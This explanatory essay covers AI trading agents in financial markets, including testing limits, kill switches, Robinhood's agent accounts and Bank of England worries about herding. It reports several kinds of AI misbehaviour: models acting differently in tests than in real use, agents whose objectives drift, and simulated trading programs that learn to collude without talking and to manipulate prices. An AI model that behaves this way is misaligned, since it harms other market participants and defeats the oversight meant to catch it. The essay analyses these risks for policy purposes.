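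Testing is less reliable for AI agents than for conventional programs. Engineers can replay a day's prices through a conventional program and normally get the same orders each time, but an agent may respond differently to the same situation. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at random, on average once in 10,000 decisions. A test of 1,000 decisions has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. If the agent then makes 5,000 decisions a day, the firm can expect a serious mistake about every two days. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, which would make a clean test record even less reassuring.

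A kill switch at the broker or exchange works on an AI agent too, because it blocks orders at a point the agent doesn't control. A switch that tells the agent to stop is weaker because it relies on the agent complying. Before restarting an agent, staff need to know why it acted as it did. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes trying to work that out for a program their own firm had written.

### Which tasks firms delegate

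Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for "lower-risk operational tasks, such as research", citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body. She gave no figures and warned that firms' use of AI could change quickly. Five months later, traders were calling agentic trading "a long way off" because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). Traders have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace, but they would also have to deal with an agent's mistakes.

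Firms had automated much of their routing and order handling before agents arrived, so an agent may add little to a job that a cheap and predictable program already does well. A language model can also take seconds to work through a problem, which is far too slow for market making. It is more useful in research, which is largely reading.

Firms therefore seem not to let agents choose what and how much to trade, or send orders unattended. An agent that only does research has no authority to act without approval, but it can still have a good deal of influence. The portfolio insurance models of 1987 also produced only recommendations, and most clients followed them until the day of the crash.

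### Robinhood lets customers' agents trade

Small investors can give AI agents more authority than many professionals do. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced a service that lets customers connect an outside AI agent to a separate account and have it make investment decisions and place orders there.

| Dimension | What a customer's agent may do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Choose stocks and buy them, but not bet on a fall in their price |
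| Size | Use only the money the customer has put in the separate account |
| Speed | Trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to |
| Revocability | Trade until the customer pauses or disconnects it, which takes one tap |

The most important protection is the limit on how much money the agent can trade. Robinhood's agent can't touch the customer's main portfolio, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* reports that a customer who deposits $2,000 can lose all of it, and that Robinhood warns an agent might cause such a loss by misreading an instruction or acting on old data. An outside agent can also read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to the comparison site Finder.

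Human approval is the weaker protection. Robinhood's product page *Put institutional power to work* says approvals are on by default, but Finder reports that this applies to Robinhood's own agents and that some customers with outside agents can't use approvals yet.

Robinhood's help page, *Trading with your agent*, tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", even when an agent picks the stock. A human broker who picked stocks for a customer would need written authorization and a supervisor's review. In June two Democratic members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC for its views on the arrangement. They accepted that agents could help investors make better decisions but raised concerns about investor protection and brokers' duties. Their press release, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), asks whether legal responsibility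 lies with brokers, AI developers or the agents themselves.

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, the news site The Information reported, or roughly one for every 400 customers. Most were experimenting, and some seemed to use the agent mainly for research. If every account held $10,000, the agents would control $700 million, less than an eighth of what portfolio insurers sold on 19 October 1987, when the market was much smaller. Finance Magnates' *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* notes that other platforms already let users run AI-driven strategies through a broker's software connection. Robinhood was unusual because it promoted the idea itself.

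Robinhood's launch is some of the better evidence for the permission hypothesis. The company advertises the separate account and the approvals under the heading "You stay in control", so it evidently expects safeguards to make customers more willing to delegate. It is unknown whether customers would have refused to delegate without these safeguards.

### The Bank of England's growing concern

Two years before Robinhood's launch, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) discussed how trading firms' use of AI could endanger financial stability. The speech was by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system. He warned that "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or amplify shocks, and that heads of trading would be held responsible, according to Global Trading's report of the speech. But in October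 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Then in June 2026 Breeden said that the Bank's regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The journalist Phoebe Seers (2026) noted that this followed years of insistence that the frameworks were sufficient.

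Breeden also said that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who approves each step, was "unlikely to be realistic" for everything agents do. Citigroup's accident supports her view, since the trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click.

Her main worry about trading was herding. If many agents respond in the same way to the same trigger, they could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. She thought this would be more dangerous if the agents' objectives had drifted from the ones their firms gave them. Portfolio insurers also sold together because they followed similar formulas, but other traders could estimate how much the insurers had left to sell. Nobody could make that estimate for agents that decide as they go. On Leland's theory of the 1987 crash, that would make a fall worse, because investors hold back from buying when they can't tell why others are selling.

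Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing market-wide halts respond to the size of a price fall, whatever its cause, and kill switches shut off a single firm or program. A switch for agents alone would have to identify their orders, perhaps with labels like those Germany introduced for algorithms in 2013. It would also remove the agents' buy orders, not just their sell orders, and a shortage of buyers was the main problem in the flash crash.

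She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. For example, a firm might penalize its agent for selling heavily into a falling market. A firm that did this alone could lose money to rivals that sold first, so the idea probably needs a rule that covers everyone.

These were questions rather than proposals, and Breeden considered cyberattacks the more immediate danger. The Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

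In November 2026 Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, on 26 November, said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, though it linked this mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee had also examined what happens when agents at different institutions react to similar information.

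### How programs could collude without talking

Suppose two trading programs both correctly calculate that a stock priced at $20 is worth $21, and every 10,000 shares they buy between them raise the price they both pay by 25 cents. If each buys 10,000 shares, they pay $20.50 and make $5,000 each. If one buys 14,000 and the other still buys 10,000, the first makes $5,600 and the second makes $4,000. If both buy 14,000, they pay $20.70 and make only $4,200 each.

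Over many rounds, programs that adjust to their results may learn, without communicating, that trading less aggressively earns them more. The price then stops at $20.50 rather than $20.70, which makes it a poorer guide to what the stock is worth.

The economist Itay Goldstein (2026) reports that his trading programs found ways to collude in simulated markets and even to manipulate prices. This can make trading harder for everyone else and prices more volatile. Investigators who suspect people of colluding usually look for communication or shared intent, but such programs may show no evidence of either.

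The simulations show that collusion is possible, but they are weak evidence about how common it would be. Goldstein's traders learned by trial and error in an artificial market, whereas many of today's agents are language models already trained on human writing. Goldstein used simulations partly because data from real markets are too limited.

### Officials who are less worried

Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, agreed in November 2025 that trades by AI programs are hard to audit. But she expected better surveillance to help catch manipulation and collusion, and thought AI "could ultimately strengthen market integrity", according to National Mortgage News' *Fed's Cook sees risk in gen AI-manipulated financial trading*. Better surveillance would do less about agents that all sell at once without manipulation or collusion.

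British regulators don't entirely agree either. In the speech *Composing the future*, the FCA's director of market oversight, Holland (2025), treats human judgment as essential and wants technology to enhance rather than replace it. This is hard to reconcile with Breeden's doubts about human oversight, unless people move from approving orders to setting limits. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), said AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation and put more emphasis on competition, collaboration and awareness of system-wide risk.

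There is also a good argument that agents need few new rules. The market access rule covers an order whether a person, a formula or an agent produced it, and the kind of capital limit Knight lacked would also contain a runaway agent. The argument fails only for herding, where every agent can stay within its own limit while their combined selling overwhelms the buyers.

### A limit or a delay?

Today's caution differs from the response to earlier disasters because firms are declining to start something rather than giving it up after a loss. Pension funds abandoned portfolio insurance after it had failed them. The flash crash led many firms to pause their trading programs for minutes, and Knight was promising more trading automation within months of nearly going bankrupt. A firm loses little by holding back now as long as its rivals do the same, so today's caution is weaker evidence of restraint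 than the pension funds' decades-long refusal to return to portfolio insurance.

Some of the traders' reasons for caution may last longer than others. Fear of rogue agents should fade if agents become more reliable. In measurements Breeden cites, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, though an agent that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily better at obeying limits. Human relationships might protect traders for longer, but the brokers on the New York exchange floor had relationships too, and cheaper programs took over much of their work.

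Limits on AI agents will face their real test when a rival earns noticeably more by letting agents trade. A pension fund's contract forbidding its manager to use unattended agents would be a lasting limit if it had no end date and survived several years of better results elsewhere. A firm that starts an agent with $1 million and raises the amount after every quarter without trouble is only delaying automation. Robinhood appears to be doing the same, since it intends to add options, cryptocurrency, futures and prediction markets after the trial phase.

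An agent can also gain authority while the rules stay the same. Suppose a trader must approve every order an agent proposes, and the agent proposes 400 a day. In the first month the trader rejects 40 a day, and a year later only one. Either the agent has improved or the trader has stopped checking. The firm could find out which by mixing deliberately bad proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the trader catches.
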